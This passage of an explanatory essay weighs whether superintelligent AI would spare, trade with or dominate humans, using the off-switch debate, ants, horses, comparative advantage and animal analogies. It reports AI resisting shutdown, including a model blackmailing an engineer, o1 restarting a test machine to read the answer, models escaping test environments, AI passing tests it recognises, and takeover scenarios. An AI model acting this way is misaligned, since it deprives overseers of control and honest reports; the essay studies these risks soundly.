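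LeCun answered that only very stupid people would build such a robot without a safeguard in its objective, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. The same arithmetic can include his safeguard as an extra reward *w* for leaving the person unharmed. The robot then leaves the person alone if 1 − *p* + *w* is greater than 1, that is, if *w* is greater than *p*. Russell and LeCun could both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether developers will manage to put a large enough *w* on everything people care about.

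As an example of people correcting an objective, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, because Facebook did get the objective wrong but was able to change it, as the system couldn't resist. A superintelligent system might be able to. LeCun's answer was a second AI designed only to stop rogue systems, which he expected to beat a general-purpose AI with similar computing power.

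He also argued that subgoals an agent adopts to achieve something else are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. The ants are a counterexample. Humans have no built-in drive to flood anthills, but wanting electricity is enough to make them do it. Orangutans lack this kind of reason to dominate because none of their projects is large enough to require land that others use.

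Zador thought killing people would rarely be a robot's best option, because a weak robot would risk retaliation and an all-powerful one could do something gentler, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador's robot would leave everyone alive, but people would no longer have any say over what it did.

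Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that everything depended on whether people can handle mismatches between an AI's objectives and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody had realised they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is an AI's best strategy, or that training produces such behaviour. Russell's coffee robot shows that it can happen in a model with one reward and one button, but gives no probability for the systems companies build.

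### When going round is worth it

As with the coffee robot, a stronger party spares a weaker one when it cares more about doing so than about what it must give up. Harris's two examples differ only in how much people must give up to spare the ants. Stepping over an ant takes a slightly longer stride, so even a faint reluctance to kill is enough to save it. Moving an office block would cost millions, and almost nobody cares that much about the ants underneath.

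The dam's builders could value the ants out of affection or curiosity, fear of reprisals, or hope of a profitable trade. Any of these reasons would protect the ants if the builders valued them enough.

Avoiding harm includes the effort of finding out who is there. A walker who never looks down kills ants that he would gladly have stepped over. A superintelligent system would presumably notice eight billion people, so if it harmed us, it would probably know what it was doing. Musk's phrase "without even thinking about it" may therefore be misleading. Being noticed is mildly good news, but only if the system cares about us at all, because then it would not kill us through ignorance.

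### How much sunlight would Earth cost?

People who favour rapid AI development sometimes argue that superintelligent systems would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Sparing the Earth would indeed cost them little. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R*, about 6,370 kilometres, on a sphere of radius *d*, about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

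π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risks, argued in 2024 that it would not leave the gap. He compared the request to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for money. The same share of Arnault's roughly $170 billion is about $77. He could afford to send you that, but he won't. He would spend it on something he wanted, and his wealth gives him no reason to want what you want. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he had nothing left, he could pay for only about two billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

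Yudkowsky adds that if an AI cared about us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because we need so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the AI doesn't care, it gains a little energy by taking that sunlight for itself.

His argument depends on at least one system wanting all the energy it could get. He expects this because companies pay for AI that solves hard problems, and solving them takes persistence. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its developers would call it a failure and build another. His evidence includes a hacking test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. The computer o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start a new copy and read out the answer. The test shows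 persistence at an assigned task. It is much weaker evidence that a system would develop an unlimited goal, and Bales thinks it remains an open question whether one would.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already disputed the claim that a superintelligence would care nothing for us, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Soares had argued that an indifferent AI would take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun, because it could have both. In reply, Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought the largest drawback of sparing us would be delay, since building as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the planet livable might slow an AI down by about a month.

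He argued that when the gain is so small, even a tiny preference for or against our survival would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In a later exchange he estimated that humans would give much more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

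The table below shows these shares on one scale. The last row uses a reader's rough figure of $100 million for Arnault's gifts to charity.

| Share of the total | Parts per trillion |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 450 |
| AI's gain from killing humans (Christiano's guess) | 1 to 1,000 |
| What humans would spend on weaker creatures (Christiano's guess) | well over 1 million |
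| Arnault's gifts to charity | about 590 million |

Yudkowsky's estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing humans falls within Christiano's range, so they hardly disagree about the amount. Yudkowsky expects an AI to place no value on us unless somebody works out how to make it care, while Christiano thinks it could easily come to care slightly by accident. The table's row for Arnault seems to support Christiano, but Arnault gave to causes he chose. An AI could likewise be generous overall and still give nothing to humans.

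Soares replied that making an AI care about us even a little, in the right way, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He pointed out that people who decided to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature greatly. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans might replace us with a version it preferred. A September 2024 overview, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, still described the dispute as unresolved.

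Yudkowsky's argument defeats the reassurance that an AI would spare us because the solar system is so large. That size means the AI would give up less by sparing us, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. The argument doesn't show that an AI would place no value on sparing us, and Christiano is right that we should be less certain about that. His main evidence, though, comes from a single species, humans, who came to care about weaker creatures without anybody designing them to. Developers also train AI on human writing and reward it for being kind, or at least for seeming kind, which might produce some real concern.

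Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Sparing humans would be a tiny sacrifice only for a system that had already won and could take its time. If several AI systems were at war, moving a few days faster could decide which one won, and perhaps none of them would be willing to slow down to protect the climate. A weaker system might also kill many people while taking over. Even if everything went as Christiano hopes, humans would depend on sunlight that an AI had chosen not to block, and they would have no way to stop it from changing its mind.

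### Twenty quadrillion ants

Ants seem to be doing well. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimate that there are 20 quadrillion of them, or 20 followed by fifteen zeros. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, calculate that this is about 2.5 million ants for every person. The first paper also estimates that ants' bodies contain more carbon than those of all wild birds and mammals combined, and a fifth as much as those of all humans.

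Schultheiss and colleagues estimated the number of ants by scaling up from counts in leaf litter and adding a conservative allowance for ants they couldn't sample. Fayle and Klimes think the true number is probably higher, because ants in soil and treetops are hard to count. But they also note that the estimate could be too high, because researchers probably prefer to sample undisturbed places, and forests generally have more ants than plantations. People may therefore have reduced the number of ants considerably without anyone measuring it.

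Still, ants have survived thousands of years of indifference from humans, a far more powerful species, which Hawking's example alone might not lead a reader to expect. A dam that floods one valley leaves the ants in the next valley unharmed.

But ants are a family of many thousands of species, while humans are only one, and the results are much worse when scientists look at individual ant species. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025), Liu, Sarnat and colleagues studied Fiji's ants using DNA from museum specimens, which holds traces of whether a population was growing or shrinking. They found that 79 per cent of the species that live only in Fiji have been declining since people arrived about 3,000 years ago. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) puts the number of species found only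 in Fiji at 88, so about 70 are in decline. The steepest losses came in the last few hundred years, with European colonisation, global trade and modern farming.

Non-native ants did well in Fiji over the same period. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, the few native species that did not decline tend to be those that can live in towns or on farmland. The researchers can't say exactly what caused the declines, but they suspect that the non-native ants are part of the cause. If so, people harmed the native ants by carrying other ants across the sea in their cargo, and they intended this harm even less than dam builders intend to flood an anthill.

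Other island insects have fared similarly. Forest once covered all of Mauritius, but people have cut down most of it in the past 400 years. *Invasions, DNA barcodes, and rapid biodiversity assessment using ants of Mauritius* reports that the ants unique to the island now live only in forest on mountaintops, and that they may be the remains of a much richer group that vanished with the lowland forest. In Fiji, the effective population size of a bee that lives in the treetops has fallen by about 99 per cent since European colonisation, according to *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees*. Effective population size is a genetic measure of how many animals contribute to the next generation, rather than the total number of bees.

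Ants also show that slight concern for other creatures may do little to protect them. Humanity devotes far more than a trillionth of its resources to conservation, but sparing the ants of Mauritius would have meant leaving most of the island as forest. Christiano's argument works for AI only if sparing humans takes as few resources as he thinks.

Whether humans are more like the common ants or the island ants depends on the size of the project. People live in deserts, on ice and in cities, and they adapt quickly to disturbed land. If AI systems built power stations and data centres over a tenth of the world's land, many people would suffer, but the species would probably survive, as the hardier ants in Fiji have. A project that covered the Sun or overheated the atmosphere would affect every place where humans live, which would put them in the position of ants confined to a single mountaintop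 in Mauritius. Humans also breed slowly, so a population needs decades to recover from a heavy loss, whereas an ant colony can replace lost workers within months.

### People can object

Unlike the ants, the people in Hawking's valley would go to meetings, hire lawyers, write to newspapers and perhaps lie down in front of the bulldozers. Opposition like this stops some dams from being built. People can also oppose a dam on behalf of animals. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. But the fish's protection depended on human decisions, and the following year Congress exempted the dam from the law. The valley was flooded soon afterwards.

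People threatened by an AI's project could sue the AI's developer, vote for a government that would stop the project, or cut off the power. Ants can do nothing comparable, so they are easier to ignore. But these options work only while AI systems still have to obey courts and governments.

The ability to resist can also put people in danger. Soares, like Dung, thinks an AI might kill people because they could interfere with it, chiefly by building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that a powerful AI could guard against this, since running several AI police officers for every person would take few resources compared with feeding the people.

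If both are right, the most dangerous time would be when AI systems were strong enough to attack people but too weak to be sure of controlling them. Once they were sure of control, they could let people live without risk to themselves, under a guard that would also prevent people from switching them off. People have the best chance of keeping their say before AI systems are strong enough to attack, while a court can still halt a project and the engineers still have to obey.

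## Would AI trade with humans? Ants, horses and comparative advantage

People who hope to live alongside powerful AI sometimes say that it would trade with us, which might give it a reason to spare us. The usual reply is that we don't trade with ants. In her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023), who later co-wrote AI Impacts' page on the second species argument, says she thinks this reply is wrong about why we don't trade with them.

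### What ants could do for us

People who use the slogan seem to assume that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we would take it. Grace objects that this treats trade as a swap of things that already exist. Much of what people pay for is work, which we can't take from ants by force, and killing them would get us only their soil and a few crumbs.

Ants could do a surprising amount for us. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, dig a tunnel for a garden pipe or check inside a wall for smoke. They could also leave our kitchens before we put down poison.

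Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar, so $5 worth might tempt them away from foraging. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. These figures are rough, but the job could take five such colonies and still cost less than an hour of human cleaning.

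Grace argues that we don't make this bargain because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them which floor to clean, or that we'll give them sugar for cleaning it. They may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. But even a little communication would allow some trade. If ants understood that they'd get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

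AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. Grace argues that useful bargains need very few concepts, even if a superintelligence has concepts as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ant's. For example, an offer to spare somebody who moves out of the way is easy to understand.

Grace concedes that one important difference makes AI less likely to trade with us. Ants can do things we can't, while AI may eventually do everything we can. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She doubts that this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and thinks humans might remain useful for a range of niche tasks for some time.

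### A biscuit for Lassie

In a comment on the essay, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that people already communicate with many animals, including some that understand payment, and still don't trade with them. The film dog Lassie got a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears, however many millions she earned for her trainer. If a dog won't cooperate, people breed dogs that will. Beekeepers take the honey, replace it with cheap syrup and kill queens that don't suit them. Gwern could think of no service a chimpanzee could provide that would be worth the $20,000 or more a year it costs to keep one, let alone the risk of an attack.

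These examples show that communication isn't enough for trade, though it still helps. One reader would give a dog many treats to stop it eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but can't explain the offer to the dog. Monkeys in Bali manage something like trade by stealing tourists' belongings and returning them for snacks. Unlike Lassie, they hold something that the tourists want and can't easily take back.

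Another reader wrote that people could trade with ant colonies only if communication took little effort, the ants kept their bargains, and there were tasks they did reliably. People would also have to lack any technology that did the same work with fewer resources, including ants engineered to eat less and accept less in return. The reader thought trade between AI and humans would fail to meet this last condition. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use people as a source of electricity. A superintelligence could instead pay people to pedal generators, and some would accept, but it would have better ways to make electricity.

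Distrust could end the trade even sooner. Suppose an AI gains $100 from each person it hires, but one in a hundred does $20,000 of damage by smashing its robots. The average loss is $200 per person, so hiring people loses money even though 99 out of 100 work honestly.

### How the weaker party can gain from trade

Comparative advantage, a principle associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives a worked example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that contains his comparison with Bernard Arnault. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

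| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, and both countries gain if they trade at a rate in between, such as two buns for one hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, which leaves each country with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted.

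The same arithmetic shows why a superintelligent AI might not trade with humans. Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at both tasks. Its comparative advantage in buns is unchanged, and Sylvania still saves five hours by trading. But Freedonia now saves only 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. If arranging the deal and checking the hot dogs takes longer than that, Freedonia will make its own.

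### Taking the land instead

Ricardo's principle compares trading with being left alone, not with conquest, and it assumes that both parties will still exist if they don't trade. Sylvanians need land and energy to survive, and Freedonia may want both.

Return to the original speeds, at which trade saves Freedonia one hour. Suppose that Sylvania's fields would cut Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 20, and that seizing and guarding them would take the equivalent of 2 hours each time. Freedonia would then need 22 hours in all, three fewer than with trade. If the Sylvanians resisted well enough to raise the cost of holding the fields to 5.5 hours, Freedonia would need 25.5 hours, and trade would be slightly better. In general, conquest pays better than trade when

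*r* − *c* > *g*,

where *r* is what the land is worth to the stronger party, *c* is the cost of taking and holding it, and *g* is the gain from trade. A party that becomes vastly more capable has less to gain from a weaker party's work and can probably overcome its resistance more cheaply. It may still want the land and energy, because being clever doesn't create more of the Earth's surface.

Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could profit from trading with Native Americans, but sometimes profit more from the land those people lived on. Colonists traded extensively with them, buying furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at times made wampum (Native American shell beads) legal currency. But this trade did not give Native Americans secure possession of their land.

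People could also lose land and energy to AI without violence. The economist Noah Smith expects comparative advantage to preserve human jobs, but only if AI doesn't compete with people for the same scarce resources. Suppose a field earns a farmer $1,000 a year and a data centre operator offers $5,000 for it. A farmer who owns the field can take the money, but a tenant farmer loses their livelihood. In both cases, less farmland is left to grow everyone's food.

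### What happened to American horses

Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need us, much as farmers need their livestock. Less than sixty years after his letter, American farmers started to need their horses much less. The horse figures below are farm census counts from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which include mules and donkeys but leave out horses that worked in towns. The tractor figures come from Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news service.

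| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | 4.7 million |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | |

The number of animals grew fivefold between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread across the country. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, explains why earlier machines didn't put horses out of work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833, after the railway had opened. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

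The internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their jobs, though it took decades. A 1915 tractor sales booklet reassured farmers that they would always need some horses for light work, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Between 1920 and 1959 the number of these animals fell by 88 per cent. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study in the South which found that replacing mules with a tractor could halve the operating cost per acre for some tasks. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

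Comparative advantage did not save horses from being replaced, and the online essay uses an example to show why. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons over one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs means 5 fewer ton-miles of haulage, against 10 for the tractor. If a farm has three acres to plough each day, giving one to the horse frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day to the farm's income. If feeding, stabling and looking after it costs $1.20 a day, the farmer loses money by keeping it.

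The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed didn't save the horses either. Readers of the essay suggested that tractors had done little to reduce the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time. AI might likewise make food very cheap while land stayed expensive. Another reader noted that horses became less useful as people rebuilt towns for cars and left nowhere to tie a horse up. An office worker could similarly become less productive if most of their colleagues were AI systems that worked too fast to follow.

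Farmers were often more sentimental about their horses than Yudkowsky's remark about the glue factory suggests, and many kept their old animals after buying a tractor. By Csorba's figures, the number of animals slaughtered in federally inspected plants equalled only 6 per cent of the fall in the population in 1940 and about 49 per cent in 1956. Much of the decline presumably happened because farmers bred fewer replacements, so a population can shrink greatly without mass slaughter. Most of the jobs horses still do, such as racing and giving pony rides, require an actual horse.

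### Why people might do better than horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers might decline as horses had. He seemed to be right in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10 per cent, but unemployment has generally stayed well below that level since. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons to expect people to do better than horses. Engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, whereas he thinks AI and humans will remain different enough to complement each other. People can use new technology and equipment to become more productive. They also own the AI systems, and can spend the profits on things that other people make.

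The claim that AI and humans will complement each other is a forecast, and tractors also complemented horses until they improved. The argument about equipment is easier to test with a simple model from the discussion of the essay on horses. It divides the economy into people working with equipment and machines working alone:

output = *A*ₕ *L*^α *K*ₕ^(1−α) + *A*ᵣ *K*ᵣ.

Here *L* is human labour, *K*ₕ is the equipment people use and *K*ᵣ is the equipment that works without them. *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive the technology is in each part, and 1 − α, the weight of equipment in human work, is usually about a third. Investors put equipment wherever it earns most, so as *A*ᵣ rises they move it away from people. Wages fall unless *A*ₕ grows at least a third as fast as *A*ᵣ. If *A*ᵣ grows by 10 per cent a year and *A*ₕ by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in about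 35 years.

Tabarrok could therefore be right, but that depends on how quickly tools that help workers improve compared with machines that replace workers. Ownership gives people a firmer advantage over horses, which owned neither the tractors nor the fields. A person with shares in an AI company could prosper even if nobody would pay for their work. But many people own no shares, and shares are worth something only while the courts and whoever controls the machines respect the owners' rights.

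### Too weak to rule us, or too strong to need us

Horses had no choice about working for farmers, and an AI that wanted human labour might also use force instead of paying for it. Bales suggests that it might want power over people to direct their work or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only if its abilities are in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control us, and a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from us.

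If AI improves gradually, it may pass through this middle range. But Bales notes that the range might not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need human labor. The danger could also be temporary, because AI might no longer have a reason to control people as it grew stronger. It might last longer if AI's abilities were uneven. A system that excelled at hacking and military strategy but had few robots would still need people to lay cables and repair power stations.

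Bales's middle range applies only to control over people, so an AI far too strong to want our labour could still want our land.

Even an AI within the middle range might find trade better than force. Countries often buy each other's goods rather than seize them because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. People attacked by an AI would probably try to shut it down, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among its rivals. Bales also cites evidence that two countries are less likely to go to war if they trade with each other, but that trade with many countries can make war more likely because each partner matters less. An AI that could buy everything it needed from other AI systems would have less reason to keep the peace with humans.

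### Why compromise usually beats war

In an online discussion of Dung's paper, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued more generally that rational parties usually do better by settling than by going to war, even if one is much stronger, because war destroys things that both sides could have kept. They don't need to share any values to reach a settlement. In simple models, economists often assume that strangers care only about themselves, and these models still don't predict constant war. But Barnett's argument only holds if both sides have good enough information and can negotiate successfully.

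Suppose humans and an AI both want resources worth 100. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, in which each side would lose 10. On average, the AI would gain 80 from fighting (90 minus 10) and humans would gain nothing (10 minus 10). Any agreement that gives the AI more than 80 and leaves something for humans is therefore better for both than war.

A critic in the discussion pointed out that the two sides might disagree about who would win. If people believed they had an even chance, they would expect 40 from fighting and refuse anything less. The AI would still insist on 80, but there is only 100 to divide. Barnett agreed that this could cause a war, and thought the chance might well be above 10 per cent. But he noted that people are already irrational, yet most are not living in a war zone at any given time. He also doubted that a war would have all the humans on one side and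 all the AIs on the other.

The critic's other objection was that people could not know whether an AI would keep its word after becoming stronger. If the AI has an even chance of winning a war today, people might agree to share the resources equally. Once its chance reaches 90 per cent, it can expect 80 from a war and has a reason to break the agreement. People who foresaw this might refuse the deal.

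Disputes over ownership can also prevent a trade. One reader of Grace's essay imagined ants offering to leave a house for $1 when poisoning them would cost $20. Another replied that the householder would call this extortion, since the ants had no right to be there. An AI that considered the land its own might react the same way to people who asked to be paid to leave. Some people, told to leave their homes or die, would turn to sabotage however good the terms were.

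Barnett is probably right that compromise is usually better than war for both sides, but humans might still get little from it. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent and the cost of war falls to 1 for each side. The AI can now expect 98 from fighting, so humans can get at most 2 of the 100 at stake by negotiating, even though compromise is still better than war for both sides.

### An income or a say

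Grace concludes that people may not easily become useless to AI, even if it takes all power from us. Her argument gives some reason to hope that we would survive and earn a living, but it doesn't suggest that we would keep a say over the future.

A trading partner can try to gain influence by threatening to stop trading. In the original example, this threat gives Sylvania little influence, because without the trade Freedonia would lose one hour and Sylvania five. If Freedonia were a thousand times faster, it would lose only 3.6 seconds. Trade can even increase the stronger party's power. Bales mentions critics who accuse the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank, and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to gain power over poorer countries. An AI that controlled people's credit and jobs might gain power over them in the same way, without threatening violence.

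Owning assets might not protect people's influence either. Barnett's critic expected humans to become a class that consumed much and produced little, and noted that such classes have often been dispossessed or killed, as landlords were after communist takeovers. Even if people had a secure income from AI companies, their governments might no longer decide anything important.

People could, however, bargain directly for a say. One reader of Grace's essay suggested that humans could sell AI systems what they need while those systems are still weak, in return for a guaranteed share of the universe later. The deal could also leave people in charge of the Earth, as in Bales's case where AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. But people would need a way to check that the AI would keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and the same reader observed that anyone who could check this might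 do better to build safe AI.

Being needed isn't enough to give anyone a say. In 1910 American farmers depended on some 24 million horses and mules, but the animals had no say in running the farms because they couldn't go on strike. Human workers can strike, but that gives them a say only while somebody needs their work.

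## Dogs, tigers and infants: comparisons that point other ways

Chimpanzees, ants and horses stand for people in the comparisons so far. In others the animal stands for AI, and people are its owners. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used one of these in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. She said that building advanced AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. It may be charming, and its owners may do everything right, but it could still tear someone's face off when it grows up. She recalled stories of chimpanzees that lived with people for years, going for walks and visiting grocery shops, until something frightened one of them and it killed the person who had brought it up. (In the best-known American case, in 2009, a pet chimpanzee called Travis maimed a friend of his owner, but she survived.)

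Matthew Barnett, who also argued that humans and AI would usually do better to compromise than to fight, objected in 2024 that Cotra could just as well have compared AI to a golden retriever as to a chimpanzee. He suspected that she passed over the dog because it would have undermined her point. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is possible, since a creature can turn on people who treated it well, but he doesn't think it shows that misalignment is likely. He sees no reason to prefer either comparison just because the chimpanzee evokes a bad feeling and the dog a good one.

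He also complains more generally that such comparisons make a speaker seem to have a worked-out model of AI when they have only a vivid picture. He notes that people who worry about AI readily find fault with comparisons to toasters or Google Maps, and thinks they should be as strict with their own comparisons.

Barnett also described what he expects instead, without arguing for it. He expects AI systems to emerge within human society, with developers shaping them to do jobs that people do now. Because they learn from human writing, they will speak our languages and share many of our concepts. They will work with us, and hundreds of millions of people will have them as friends. Progress will probably be gradual, and regulation will increase as the effects grow. He acknowledged that plenty could still go wrong.

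One reader replied that Barnett was still arguing by analogy. Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but he gave no detailed model or concrete predictions, so he was relying on intuitions about what counts as straightforward. Someone who compares AI to an animal at least makes the comparison explicit. The reply is fair, because Barnett's picture treats AI systems much like new colleagues or a new generation, and it extends a pattern he saw in weaker systems to more capable ones.

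Part of his forecast has held up, since AI has spread quickly through ordinary work. He also expected engineers to determine AI's behaviour directly, but that part has held up less well. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems.

### Bred or only raised

| Comparison | Stands for AI | Who shaped whom | Who decides | Is the weaker party safe? |
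|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and owner | The dog | People bred dogs | The owner | The dog usually is |
| Chimpanzee or tiger cub and owner | The animal | Evolution shaped the animal, and the owner only raises it | The owner, until the animal is too strong | The owner is not |
| Pet rabbit or pet tiger | The tiger | People bred rabbits but not tigers | Whoever can restrain the other | The rabbit is, but a tiger's owner is not |
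| House cat and owner | The owner | People have bred cats, though less than dogs | The owner | The cat is, while somebody wants it |
| Infant and mother | The mother | Evolution shaped both | The mother, but the infant can direct her attention | The infant usually is |

Cotra prefers to compare AI to animals rather than to Google Maps because of how it is made. Engineers designed Google Maps and wrote its code, whereas developers produce modern AI through an automatic search whose results they don't fully understand. To her this feels more like "breeding or raising". But breeding and raising have very different results. A chimpanzee raised in a house learns human habits but has the inherited drives of wild chimpanzees. A golden retriever descends from animals that people selected for thousands of years, so its owners start with a creature inclined to get on with them.

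Training an AI is like breeding a dog in the way that matters most to Barnett, because it shapes the system's motives as well as its behavior. An AI also has no wild ancestor whose drives it could inherit. But Cotra points out that developers are trying to make AI creative, able to act on its own and aware of its situation. No breeder wants these traits in a family dog, and they could help an AI escape human control.

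Breeders could also check their results easily. A puppy that bites children does so in front of the breeder, because it doesn't know that anyone is judging it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, worries that AI will know when it is being judged. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. An AI that recognised a test could pass it without having the motives its developers wanted, much like Dung's chess champion losing on purpose.

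Cotra worries about AI's motives rather than its understanding. She thinks a lion cub probably understands what objects are and how they move much as we do, and that AI will share even more of our concepts because it learns from our words. But AI could still want things that we don't, so Barnett's point that it will be fluent in our languages does little to answer her.

Dogs also fall short as a model of superintelligence, because people have always been cleverer than their dogs. Selective breeding can make an animal eager to please, but dogs provide little evidence about whether that eagerness would last if the animal became cleverer than its breeders.

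### Hinton's tiger and Smith's rabbit

Hinton has often compared AI to a tiger cub. In April 2025, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* quoted him as saying that "the best way to understand it emotionally" is to picture someone with a very cute cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. By saying "emotionally", Hinton partly concedes Barnett's charge, since he chose the tiger for the feeling it gives. But he only advises worrying until there is good evidence of safety, and that advice doesn't depend on a tiger being a likely model of AI.

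In Shanghai that July, Hinton said the keeper of a tiger can either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and that we have no way to get rid of AI, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in Shanghai*. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said the reason we can't get rid of AI is that it offers too many benefits. That is a different claim, because people can give up a benefit if the danger is great enough, and Hinton himself has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. He has also updated the tiger cub comparison. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him as saying that the cub "can already blackmail you", after tests in which a language model threatened an engineer who was about to shut it down.

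A real tiger can kill its owner, but it can't blackmail anyone or take over the household. Tigers are far stronger than people, yet people have decided where tigers may live, and only a few thousand remain in the wild. The tiger cub comparison therefore illustrates the risk of being killed. To illustrate how humanity could lose its say, the cub would have to be good at planning and persuasion, as in Hinton's updated version. Reports of his estimates also blur the distinction between being killed and losing control. CBS News gives 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI will eventually take control, while Egan gives the same range as the chance that it will wipe out humanity.

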